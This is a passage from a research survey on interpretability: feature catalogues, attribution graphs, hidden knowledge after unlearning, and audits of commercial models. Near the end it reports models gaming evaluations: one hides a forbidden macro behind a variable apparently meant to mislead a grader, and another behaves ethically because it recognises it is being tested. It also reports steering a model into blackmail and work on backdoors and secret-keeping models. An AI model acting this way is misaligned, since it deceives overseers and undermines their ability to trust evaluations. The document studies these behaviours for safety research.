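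They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, and the score shows where it placed the right one, from 0 for first to 1 for last:

| Information given about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
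| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Random ordering would score 0.5. In the best result, the right feature ranks at about position 2.4 of five on average, compared with 2.8 when using activating texts alone. This is a modest gain on a very small test, and real cases may have no effective feature. Still, it suggests that a catalogue entry should record what a feature connects to. The researchers found the same pattern among features related to desperation. Only one connected to features for acting on desperation, and it was the only one that could steer Claude Haiku 4.5 into blackmail in a test scenario.

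Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, predict a feature's effects from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. For each feature in dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, they calculate which input words would activate it, which output words it promotes, and how it would affect attention in the next layer, including both what a position attends to and how much attention it receives from other positions.

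Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if the ten words it promotes most are similar in spelling and in the model's own representation, and if its effect is concentrated on a few words. By this standard, about a quarter of Gemma's features are semantic. In Llama, the share rises from almost none in the first layers to more than half in the last. These shares depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose by inspection. The test would also probably exclude a feature for sarcasm, because sarcasm has no vocabulary of its own.

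Switching features off supported the predictions. Turning off a semantic feature typically changed the score of the word it promotes most by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of matched size. A change of 0.8 roughly doubles or halves a word's odds. Features identified from the weights as directing attention also affected it much more than matched features did. The typical ratio was at least 43 for features that control where a position attends, and at least 9 for features that attract attention.

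Some of these attention features may not represent a concept that can be named. A feature that makes one position attend to another can strongly affect the output, but a label based on the texts that activate it would not describe that function. The method also covers only direct effects on the output and the next layer, so it can miss a feature that affects the output through a longer chain of steps.

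### Abilities with no entry of their own

The reverse error is to conclude that a model lacks an ability because the catalogue has no entry for it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 silently calculated 3² − 2, for example, it represented "nine" and then "seven", which any catalogue would contain. The ability lies in how the model gets from one to the next. A model might also plan a poisoning using only its concepts for gardening products, doses and dinner guests. As with facts, a list of concepts doesn't show how the model can combine them.

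A model can also use information that a probe barely detects. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model trained to count shapes. They copied the middle-layer activation for one shape in a picture of two into the same place in a picture that contained only that shape. The model's count changed from one to two, although probes at those layers could not read the count accurately from the activations for individual shapes. In the last layers, probes read the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activations no longer changed the answer. By then, the model had apparently moved the count to the position from which it answers. Each middle-layer activation seems to carry only part of the count, since copying the activations for three shapes from a picture of four never raised the answer to four.

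## Whether skills and procedures can be listed

A skill such as adding two numbers takes several steps, usually spread over many layers, while a feature is active at one layer and one position. An entry for a skill would therefore have to describe more than the concepts involved. Researchers have tried several candidates for such an entry, from single vectors that trigger a task to maps of the steps that carry it out.

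### Vectors that set off a task

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:", a model will usually continue with "dry". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* that a few attention heads carry a compact representation of the task to the end of the prompt, and that researchers can copy this representation into an unrelated prompt.

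To build a function vector for antonyms, researchers ran many prompts containing example antonym pairs through the model and averaged each attention head's output at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer showed what the task was, and inserted one head's average output at a time. They kept the heads that did most to restore the right answer across all their tasks. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, they kept ten. The function vector is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs on antonym prompts.

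Adding this vector about a third of the way through the network makes the model produce antonyms without any examples. Across six tasks, adding such vectors raised accuracy on a word given alone from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. The method also works in ordinary sentences. When prompted with "When I think of the word [X], it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite of X 0.3% of the time on its own and 67.7% with the vector. These figures cover only words that the model got right when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector triggers.

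A function vector is closer to the name of a procedure than to the procedure itself. The antonym vector does not contain the antonyms, because a fixed shift that turned "hot" into "cold" would also have to turn "cold" back into "hot", and only a shift of zero could do both. Adding the vector in the last layers has little effect, which suggests that later layers carry out the task. A name might be enough for a catalogue, especially as Todd and colleagues could sometimes add vectors together to trigger a combined task. But they had to choose each of their 40 or so tasks and collect examples of it first. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) used the same method to compute function vectors for three Llama 3 models, again from tasks chosen in advance.

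### Features for operations

Dictionaries may already contain features for procedures. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes value-like features, which are tied to particular information, such as the concept of Paris, from pointer-like features, which support an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying a word.

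Researchers looked for pointer-like features in three dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model four tasks, three of which used random words or invented terms so that it could not rely on facts it knew, and kept the features that were active on at least 90% of the examples. This left between 4 and 78 features for each combination of task and dictionary. In one task, the prompt assigned arbitrary labels to sets of trigger words, and the model had to spot the triggers in a new list and give the right label. Switching off nine features in the TopK dictionary cut its accuracy on this task from 100% to 18.4%, while switching off nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

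Hoang and colleagues then removed each feature in many different contexts and compared the changes in the model's output. Of 239 pointer-like features, counted separately for each task and dictionary, only three pushed the output in the same direction across contexts. This makes sense, because copying "apple" and copying "car" require different words. The variation also makes these features hard to name, since neither the words they promote nor the random words around them show what operation they perform.

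For comparison, the researchers used features that control which country the model places a city in. Only 25 of about 10,600 had a single consistent direction, but between 14% and 36%, depending on the dictionary, had effects confined to a few directions. None of these features was also in the pointer-like group. This lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers selected the two groups by different rules. A feature active on nearly every example of a task might also be tracking the prompt's layout, which the model needs in order to answer but which isn't a skill.

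### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A sparse autoencoder describes what is in an activation but not how the model computed it. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input, using a few active features, so that these features can stand in for the block's neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For the third layer, for example, the prediction is

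ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃,

where a₁ lists the strengths of the features at layer 1 and the matrix D₁₃ turns them into a contribution to layer 3. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.

To explain one answer, the researchers fix the attention patterns at the values they had on that prompt and add error terms that make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. Each feature's input is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors:

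contribution = strength of the earlier feature × weight of the connection.

An attribution graph is a map of these contributions. It can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers keep only the most influential ones and group similar features by hand. Because the graph describes a substitute model, they test the main conclusions they draw from it by changing features in the real model.

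*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the graph for "36+59=". Claude works along two paths at once. On the first, which is approximate, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the second, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for that pair of digits, and then to one for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the right answer.

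The feature for the pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues show why the model needs a step of this kind. A feature adds a contribution p from the first number to a contribution q from the second, and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. If a feature for "the sum is 5" were active on both 1+4 and 2+3, then p(1) + q(4) and p(2) + q(3) would both pass the threshold. But p(1) + q(3) and p(2) + q(4) have the same combined total, so at least one of them would pass too, and the feature would also be active on 1+3 or 2+4.

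Changing the features in Claude itself mostly confirmed the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9+9. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6+6.

When asked how it got 95, Claude described a different method. It said that it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same features as before. They point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add by a separate process, so the two need not match. Claude was right that it can add, but a developer who asked it to list its procedures would have recorded one that does not appear in the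 graph.

The feature for 6 and 9 also shows how widely a model can reuse part of a skill. It is active in tables of astronomical measurements, where Claude has to predict when an observation ends, and in academic references. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude predicts the year 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead.

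Someone who labelled this feature from ordinary text might never connect it with addition. Ameisen and colleagues say they first mistook a feature of this kind for one that detects sums ending in 5. They could correct the mistake because they could check every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. No such complete test exists for persuasion or planning an experiment.

### What the graphs leave out

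Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. Even those graphs describe only a small part of what the model was doing. Researchers at several other organisations have since replicated and extended the method, with results collected on the website Neuronpedia.

The largest omission in the original method was attention. The graphs included the information that attention moved but did not show why that information was moved. When Claude chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph showed only that it answered "B" because it had attended to option B. The graph left out the more interesting step, which is how Claude selected the option to attend to.

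*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled much of this gap. An attention head scores a pair of positions by multiplying information from each, so researchers can split the score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. For the history question, the heads responded to features that mark a correct answer, and moving those features to another option changed Claude's choice. The method also partly explained how Claude finds antonyms. When Claude was asked in French for the opposite of "petit", a limited set of heads turned features for "small" into features for "large". When the researchers suppressed the features for "opposite", Claude gave synonyms instead.

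This extension still does not automatically show why a head didn't attend to the other positions, which matters because positions compete for attention. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents another way to explain attention that needs no transcoder and only one run of the model.

Error terms are another problem, especially on unusual text. In one test, Claude refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. The graph was almost entirely error at the scrambled words, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal. The graphs also show only active features by default, so they can miss cases where a model may have given an answer because something kept a feature inactive.

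### When one skill has several circuits

An attribution graph explains only one answer, so to describe a skill, researchers usually collect many examples of a task and look for components that matter across all of them. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used six tasks and five models to test whether the resulting circuits would make good catalogue entries. For each example, they kept the 10% of components that contributed most to the answer. They defined the task's circuit as the components kept in at least half the examples.

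When the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, 89% of a typical example's circuit came from the shared set. But switching off a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off the circuits of other tasks. When the components were individual neurons, the circuits were specific to their tasks, but only about 4% of a typical example's neurons came from the shared set. These figures come from one standard method of scoring components. A second method gave broadly similar results but often chose different components. The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, where 1 means identical, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

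A task that people regard as one skill may also involve several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) compared variants of the same task. In one task, the prompt says which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. A circuit for questions about the first object reproduced 93% of Qwen2.5-7B's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. Across 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant's examples in only 43 cases. In 86 cases only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did.

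The usual methods can hide this variety. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes, they got a single circuit that scored well on both, although the circuit for addition alone was useless for boxes. They therefore propose grouping examples by which connections matter most for each, without using task labels, and finding a circuit for each group. The groups' circuits behaved differently, but Rai and colleagues treat them as hypotheses about separate mechanisms.

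### Reasoning behaviours

Models trained to reason at length before answering show habits such as checking a result or backtracking from a failed approach. Several studies have found directions in the activations that produce or alter these behaviours. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for the behaviours without a prior list. They averaged the activations within each sentence of a model's reasoning and trained very small sparse autoencoders, with 5 to 50 features, on these averages. A language model then named each feature from the sentences that activated it.

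The researchers selected lists of 5 to 15 categories per model. For one model, 14 of the 15 names matched ones that people had written, and repeated training runs shared 93% of their features, far more than runs of large dictionaries do. The lists' small size probably explains much of this stability, but it also limits what they can show. The researchers measure completeness by how confidently a language model can assign sentences to the categories, so a rare kind of reasoning could be included in a broad category without lowering the score much. The lists also lean towards mathematics.

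Venhoff and colleagues used these categories to study what reasoning training adds. For each category, they learned a vector that pushes a base model, which has not had this training, towards that behaviour. They then ran the base model alongside the reasoning model. Wherever the two would have produced different next tokens, they used the reasoning model's activation to select a category and added the matching vector to the base model. For one 32-billion-parameter model, this raised the base model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the reasoning model's 97.2%.

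Across three sets of mathematics problems, the method closed about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that this training mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. For models trained to imitate another model's written reasoning, the method closed only 11% of the gap. Those models may have learned new behaviours from the models they imitated, or the vectors may have captured their behaviours poorly.

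The base model had a lot of help, because the reasoning model determined both where to change course and which kind of step to take. But 15 vectors could hardly contain the answers to hundreds of problems, and choosing the category at random reduced the recovered share from about 77% to between 20% and 28% in the two models tested. This is good evidence that the base models could already carry out many of the steps. Two models could therefore have the same list of reasoning skills but very different abilities, because the list would not record when each model uses those skills.

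*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning training strengthens some such behaviours more than others. The three it strengthened most were more common in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models at every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The behaviours it left largely unchanged were at least as common in the chat models at the largest size.

### Finding skills nobody has named

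Most of these methods explain a skill that somebody has already noticed. Attribution graphs can reveal an unexpected procedure, as they did for addition, but a person still has to choose the prompt. Rai and colleagues can separate mechanisms without labels, but only within the examples they supply. The lists from Venhoff and colleagues come closest to an inventory, although they cover only broad types of step in written reasoning. Researchers can also work without a list of tasks by describing attention heads from their weights or splitting weight matrices into components, but neither method has yet produced a list of a large model's skills.

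Researchers could try to build a wider inventory by tracing thousands of varied prompts and grouping the graphs. Lindsey and colleagues say the overall picture in a graph usually becomes clear within one or two hours. At that rate, 10,000 prompts would take 10,000 to 20,000 hours of expert work. If a quarter succeeded, they would produce about 2,500 explanations, many describing the same skills. AI agents could do much of the reading, but merging the results would still be difficult, because even a very simple shared step can look different from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

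Connections that hold for every prompt would avoid some of this repetition. Ameisen and colleagues could interpret these connections for addition, but mostly found them hard to understand outside it. Even for addition, a small research model had 2,931 prominent features, so a single skill could take up thousands of entries in a catalogue. Tracing also fails on many prompts, which would hamper a search for dangerous skills. Lindsey and colleagues think their method would quite likely miss a computation that mattered for safety, and that finding nothing would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

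## Knowledge that no longer shows in behaviour

A model can hold knowledge that its answers never reveal. It may be unable to produce a fact it represents, its developers may have trained it not to give certain answers, or it may have learned to keep a secret. Ordinary questioning is least reliable in these cases, so tools that read the network directly ought to be most useful. The need for them may also be growing. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic worries about learning less from models' answers and written reasoning as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

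### Facts a model encodes but does not state

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a way to measure hidden knowledge. It starts with a question, some correct answers to it, some plausible wrong ones, and a method that uses the model to give each answer a score. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to that method, is

K = pairs where the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

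A scoring method is external if it uses only the probabilities the model gives to words, and internal if it can also use the model's activations. The model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method has a higher average K than every external method, by a statistically significant margin.

Gekhman and colleagues tried three external methods. Two use the probability that the model would generate the answer, one with a correction for length and one without. In the third, they ask the model whether a proposed answer is correct and use the probability it assigns to "True". Their internal method is a linear probe on the model's activation after the model has processed the question and the answer.

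In one example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Pairing each of the two correct candidates, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model was most likely to answer "BMW", and its generation probabilities put only three of the eight pairs in the right order, so K was 0.375. Asking it to check each answer raised K to 0.625. The probe got all eight pairs right, so K was 1, even though it gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 0.465 and "Volvo" narrowly beat the best wrong answer, by 0.080 to 0.065.

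The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters generated about 1,000 answers each per question, and the researchers added the true answer if it was missing. On average, K was 40% higher for the probe than for the best external method. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. Asking the model to check an answer was always the best external method, so a model can often confirm a fact it would rarely produce.

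For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated that answer in 1,000 attempts. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because with 100 wrong candidates a random ranking would put the true answer first only about 1% of the time.

The gap could be smaller or larger than measured. The researchers used one wording per question and three external methods, so a better way of asking might draw out more knowledge. A better internal method might also find more than a single linear probe does.

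The probe was much less useful for answering questions. Choosing the generated answer that the probe scored highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the true answers missing from the candidates, but they could do so only because they already knew those answers. The probe can identify a fact that somebody proposes, but this falls far short of listing the facts a model knows.

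### What unlearning trains

Developers sometimes want to remove private or dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Unlearning is further training that uses two sets of examples, a forget set with the unwanted knowledge and a retain set with knowledge the model should keep. One of the simplest methods, gradient difference, minimises

loss on the retain set − loss on the forget set,

so it pushes the model to predict the forget set badly. Other methods disrupt the model's activations on the unwanted texts. RMU, for instance, pushes them towards a fixed random direction.

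These unlearning objectives don't distinguish between losing a fact and learning not to state it. Suppose a few neurons together add 3 to the score for the right answer. Unlearning could reduce their contribution to 0, or it could leave them unchanged and make another neuron subtract 3. The model's answers would be the same either way.

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning erases knowledge or hides it. They estimated each unit's influence on an answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that activation. A unit supports the answer if the result is positive and suppresses it if the result is negative. They then made two 3-billion-parameter models unlearn facts about celebrities. With most methods, the suppressing influence grew much more than the supporting influence shrank.

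If the original units are still intact, later training that disturbs the suppressors should bring some facts back. Yang and colleagues retrained the unlearned models on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest. Llama 3.2's accuracy rose from 0% to between 18% and 68%, depending on the unlearning method. Training on unrelated instructions instead raised it to between 14% and 33%. These smaller rises are weak evidence, because random guessing would give about 33%.

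Their own method, SSIUU, extends gradient difference with a penalty for any growth in suppressing influence. This cut the recovery after training on a tenth of the facts from 48% to 15%. An analysis of the model's units also showed the supporting influence falling in every layer. The drop in recovery is more convincing, because SSIUU trains directly on the measure of influence used in the unit analysis.

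### Hidden cybersecurity knowledge

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had undergone unlearning to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the main figures in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). On the usual test, where the model chooses A, B, C or D, some of the models scored close to 25%, the same as guessing. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

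This comparison is an external method in Gekhman and colleagues' sense, so discovering that the knowledge was still there didn't require an internal tool. Examining the neurons helped to show how the methods had hidden it. Some methods seem to have changed the model so that reading about cybersecurity disrupts its computation. With others, the right answer appears to form partway through the network, and later layers suppress it.

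For two of the methods, reversing part of the changes unlearning had made inside the model raised the share of questions where the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. This is strong evidence that the knowledge had survived, because the same reversal was applied to every question and could hardly have supplied a different answer to each. The nine models that did worse on the probability comparison may not have lost the knowledge either. The methods that look most successful on the usual test seem to work like a switch, which could lower both scores without removing the knowledge.

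Harder questioning can also expose hidden knowledge. In a controlled study at Microsoft Research, changing the questions and using strategic prompts revealed facts that standard tests had counted as forgotten (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, 2026). The researchers recovered the facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

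### Attempts at deeper removal

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to choose what to remove. It compares texts about the dangerous subject with harmless texts from the same field, and selects features much more active on the dangerous ones. It then trains the model to suppress those features on the dangerous texts while keeping the model's activations on the harmless texts close to their original values.

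The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 25%:

| | Biosecurity questions | Ordinary biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.3% | 76.8% |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% |
| ELM, another earlier method | 41.4% | 62.2% |

The model also wrote more fluently about biology after CRISP than after the other two methods. These results show that CRISP is precise, but they come from the kind of test that made several of the cybersecurity models appear to know less than they did. CRISP's training objective requires only suppression on dangerous texts, which a switch could also achieve. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that some information may remain and that they have not tested whether an attacker could extract it.

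Their feature analysis also shows how a catalogue could mislead a safety team. Someone searching the labels for biological threats would have missed two relevant features that the method selected for Gemma 2 2B. One has a label about flowers but also responds to texts about viral replication. The other has a label about financial crises but also responds to texts about poisoning and terrorism.

Other researchers have looked for knowledge that existing methods leave behind. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) use features to edit the weights directly. In *Don’t Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspect that part of the problem is the embedding layer, which turns each token into its first vector and is overlooked by most methods.

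*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) takes a more drastic approach. After unlearning, the researchers add noise to a copy of the model's weights and train the copy to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. Knowledge that no longer affects those outputs should mostly not transfer to the copy. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining a model from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60–80% of the compute. This result is better evidence of removal than a low test score, because the comparison is with a model that never learned the material. But the method would be very expensive for a large commercial model.

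### Checking that the knowledge was already there

A test for hidden knowledge can accidentally supply that knowledge. If a probe's training data includes the correct answer to a question, the probe could memorise that answer and repeat it later. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained their probe on a separate set of questions and checked that these did not reveal the test answers. They mostly used questions that the model already answered correctly, so that the probe would learn how the model represents a right answer. They also had the probe compare several answers to the same question, so that it couldn't succeed just by distinguishing easy questions from hard ones.

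The probe might still have learned what correct answers generally look like, such as that a well-known record label is a safer guess than an obscure one. A control task with random labels would not catch this. A better control is to train the same kind of probe on a model that never learned the facts. If the probe scored 80% on the unlearned model and 70% on the control model (invented figures), only the 10-point difference would be evidence that knowledge remained.

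*From Dormant to Deleted* uses a control of this kind for image classifiers. After unlearning, the classifiers were right about 50% of the time on the images they were supposed to forget. More training on only the images they were supposed to remember raised this accuracy to nearly 100%. The same training left accuracy at 50% for a classifier trained from scratch without the forgotten images. The extra training had therefore revived something that was still in the weights after unlearning. Training a large language model from scratch is usually too expensive to allow this comparison.

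Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some retraining tests put a substantial amount of new information into the model. One remedy is to retrain on some of the forgotten facts and test only on others that nobody could deduce from them. Deeb and Roger did this in 2024 and report in their abstract that the models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. They also warn that unlearning may look more robust than it is when a test uses facts added in a later round of training instead of facts from the original training. Many tests use such added facts, often about fictional people, because researchers can then be sure where the model learned them.

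A model's answer can also come from the text in front of it rather than from its weights. After unlearning, some reasoning models leave a fact out of their answers but still mention it in their written reasoning, which looks like proof that the weights still store it. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, replaced the reasoning with a short passage that did not contain the material. In one training run, with the weights unchanged, this lowered the rate of correct answers by as much as the gap that had seemed to show hidden memory.

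*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studies two-layer networks trained on logical rules. Researchers can read the stored rules directly from the weights of such networks, without a probe, but nobody can yet do that for a language model.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested whether auditors can uncover a model's secret. They trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model, for instance, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. Another language model, acting as an auditor, then tried to guess each secret. Some of its techniques read the trained model's internal activity, and others used only the model's text.

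Asking the model directly fails by design, but prefilling worked very well. In prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Techniques based on this were the most effective in all three settings, and none of the internal tools tested did better.

Internal tools have improved since then. Activation oracles identified secret words far more often than earlier interpretability methods, though they still missed most of the words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents given the team's written descriptions of activations outperformed the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. This comparison narrows the search to what fine-tuning changed, but it requires access to the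 original model.

A secret such as the user's gender affects many replies, so it is probably active on many of the prompts an auditor might try. A backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, is harder to find. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering. A direction based on six general questions, taken from earlier work on detecting such models, did no better than random directions. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but a user who suspected a backdoor would not know the trigger. The general direction might still work for detection, since directions that work well in a probe often work poorly for steering.

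Investigators in all three kinds of study started with some idea of what to look for. Gekhman and colleagues had the correct answers, the unlearning researchers knew what the training was supposed to remove, and the auditor in Cywiński and colleagues' study knew there was a secret to find. A developer with a new model may have no such information. To find an unexpected fact with Gekhman and colleagues' probe, the developer would have to think of the right question and include the right answer among the candidates.

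## Safety-relevant features in production models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all used interpretability tools on their own commercial models. How researchers came to each finding matters in judging whether such tools could produce a catalogue. If they had to think of deception before they could find a feature for it, the dictionary of features was searchable but might not have revealed deception to someone who wasn't looking for it.

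### Searching Claude 3 Sonnet for hazards

In the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found features for lying, power-seeking, sycophancy, backdoors in code, and dangerous subjects such as making biological weapons. Some are quite abstract. For instance, the same feature can respond to both code with a security hole and general discussion of security holes.

The researchers found most of these features through targeted searches, since nobody could read all 34 million entries. They wrote short prompts about a hazard and checked which features were most active on the relevant words. Sometimes they used several prompts and kept only features that were active on the examples and inactive on the counterexamples. This is much quicker than training a probe, because the features already exist and one prompt may be enough. But a feature for a hazard that nobody wrote a prompt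 about would have stayed unread.

In a more open search, the researchers asked Claude about itself and looked at which features were active as it began to answer, without choosing in advance which concepts to look for. The active features included ones for robots, destructive AI, ghosts and being trapped. These results are probably less alarming than they sound, because Claude learned from a great deal of fiction, which includes many scenes where somebody questions an artificial mind.

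Steering confirmed that several of the features can affect behaviour. Strengthening a feature for scam emails made Claude write a scam email, which it normally refused to do. Strengthening a feature for sycophantic praise made it flatter the user absurdly, and strengthening one for unsafe code made it write a program with a common security hole. These effects required activations well above the normal range, so they are not evidence of how Claude normally behaved, and the search did not find a hazard in Claude.

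### Explaining faults that had already appeared

Later work often started from a fault already noticed in a model's behaviour. One example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad examples from one narrow area, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They compared the activity of GPT-4o's dictionary features before and after such training, picked out the features whose activity had increased most, and tested them by steering.

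The feature that most strongly controlled the behaviour was one the researchers called the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model give harmful answers, and suppressing it made the retrained models give fewer. This is a better example of discovery than the search for deception, because comparing the models before and after retraining produced the candidates without anyone having to suggest a villainous persona beforehand. But the researchers already knew that something had gone wrong, and they had a copy of the model from before retraining.

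Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated this with natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into short written descriptions. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, the only plausible cue for a Russian reply. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. In five such conversations, each answered in a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the reply began, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

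The model seemed to have learned to guess the user's "real" native language. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that they could have thought of the right question to ask an activation oracle, which seems a fair point in favour of a tool that describes activations without needing a specific question.

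Another case shows how easy it is to misread a single entry. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem using a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported a more innocent explanation. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Claude was still reading the problem, and its final answer drew more on this earlier result than on the tool's. An alarm based on a deception feature might have gone off here without showing any of this.

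In one case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a training task prohibited macros (small reusable pieces of code), but the model used one and added a variable indicating that it hadn't. The model gave no reason in its written output. The interpretability tool's descriptions treated the variable as a way to mislead a grader. The rule violation was already visible in the code, and the tool added evidence about the motive.

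Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions of this kind correspond to anything the model uses. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then used the same editing method as for the rabbit couplet, changing the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty. Odd answers became much more common, and steering with a random vector had less effect. The edit did not specify which number to choose, so the descriptions probably contained information about the reward itself. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

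### Models that suspect a test

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found no misaligned behaviour in its usual tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

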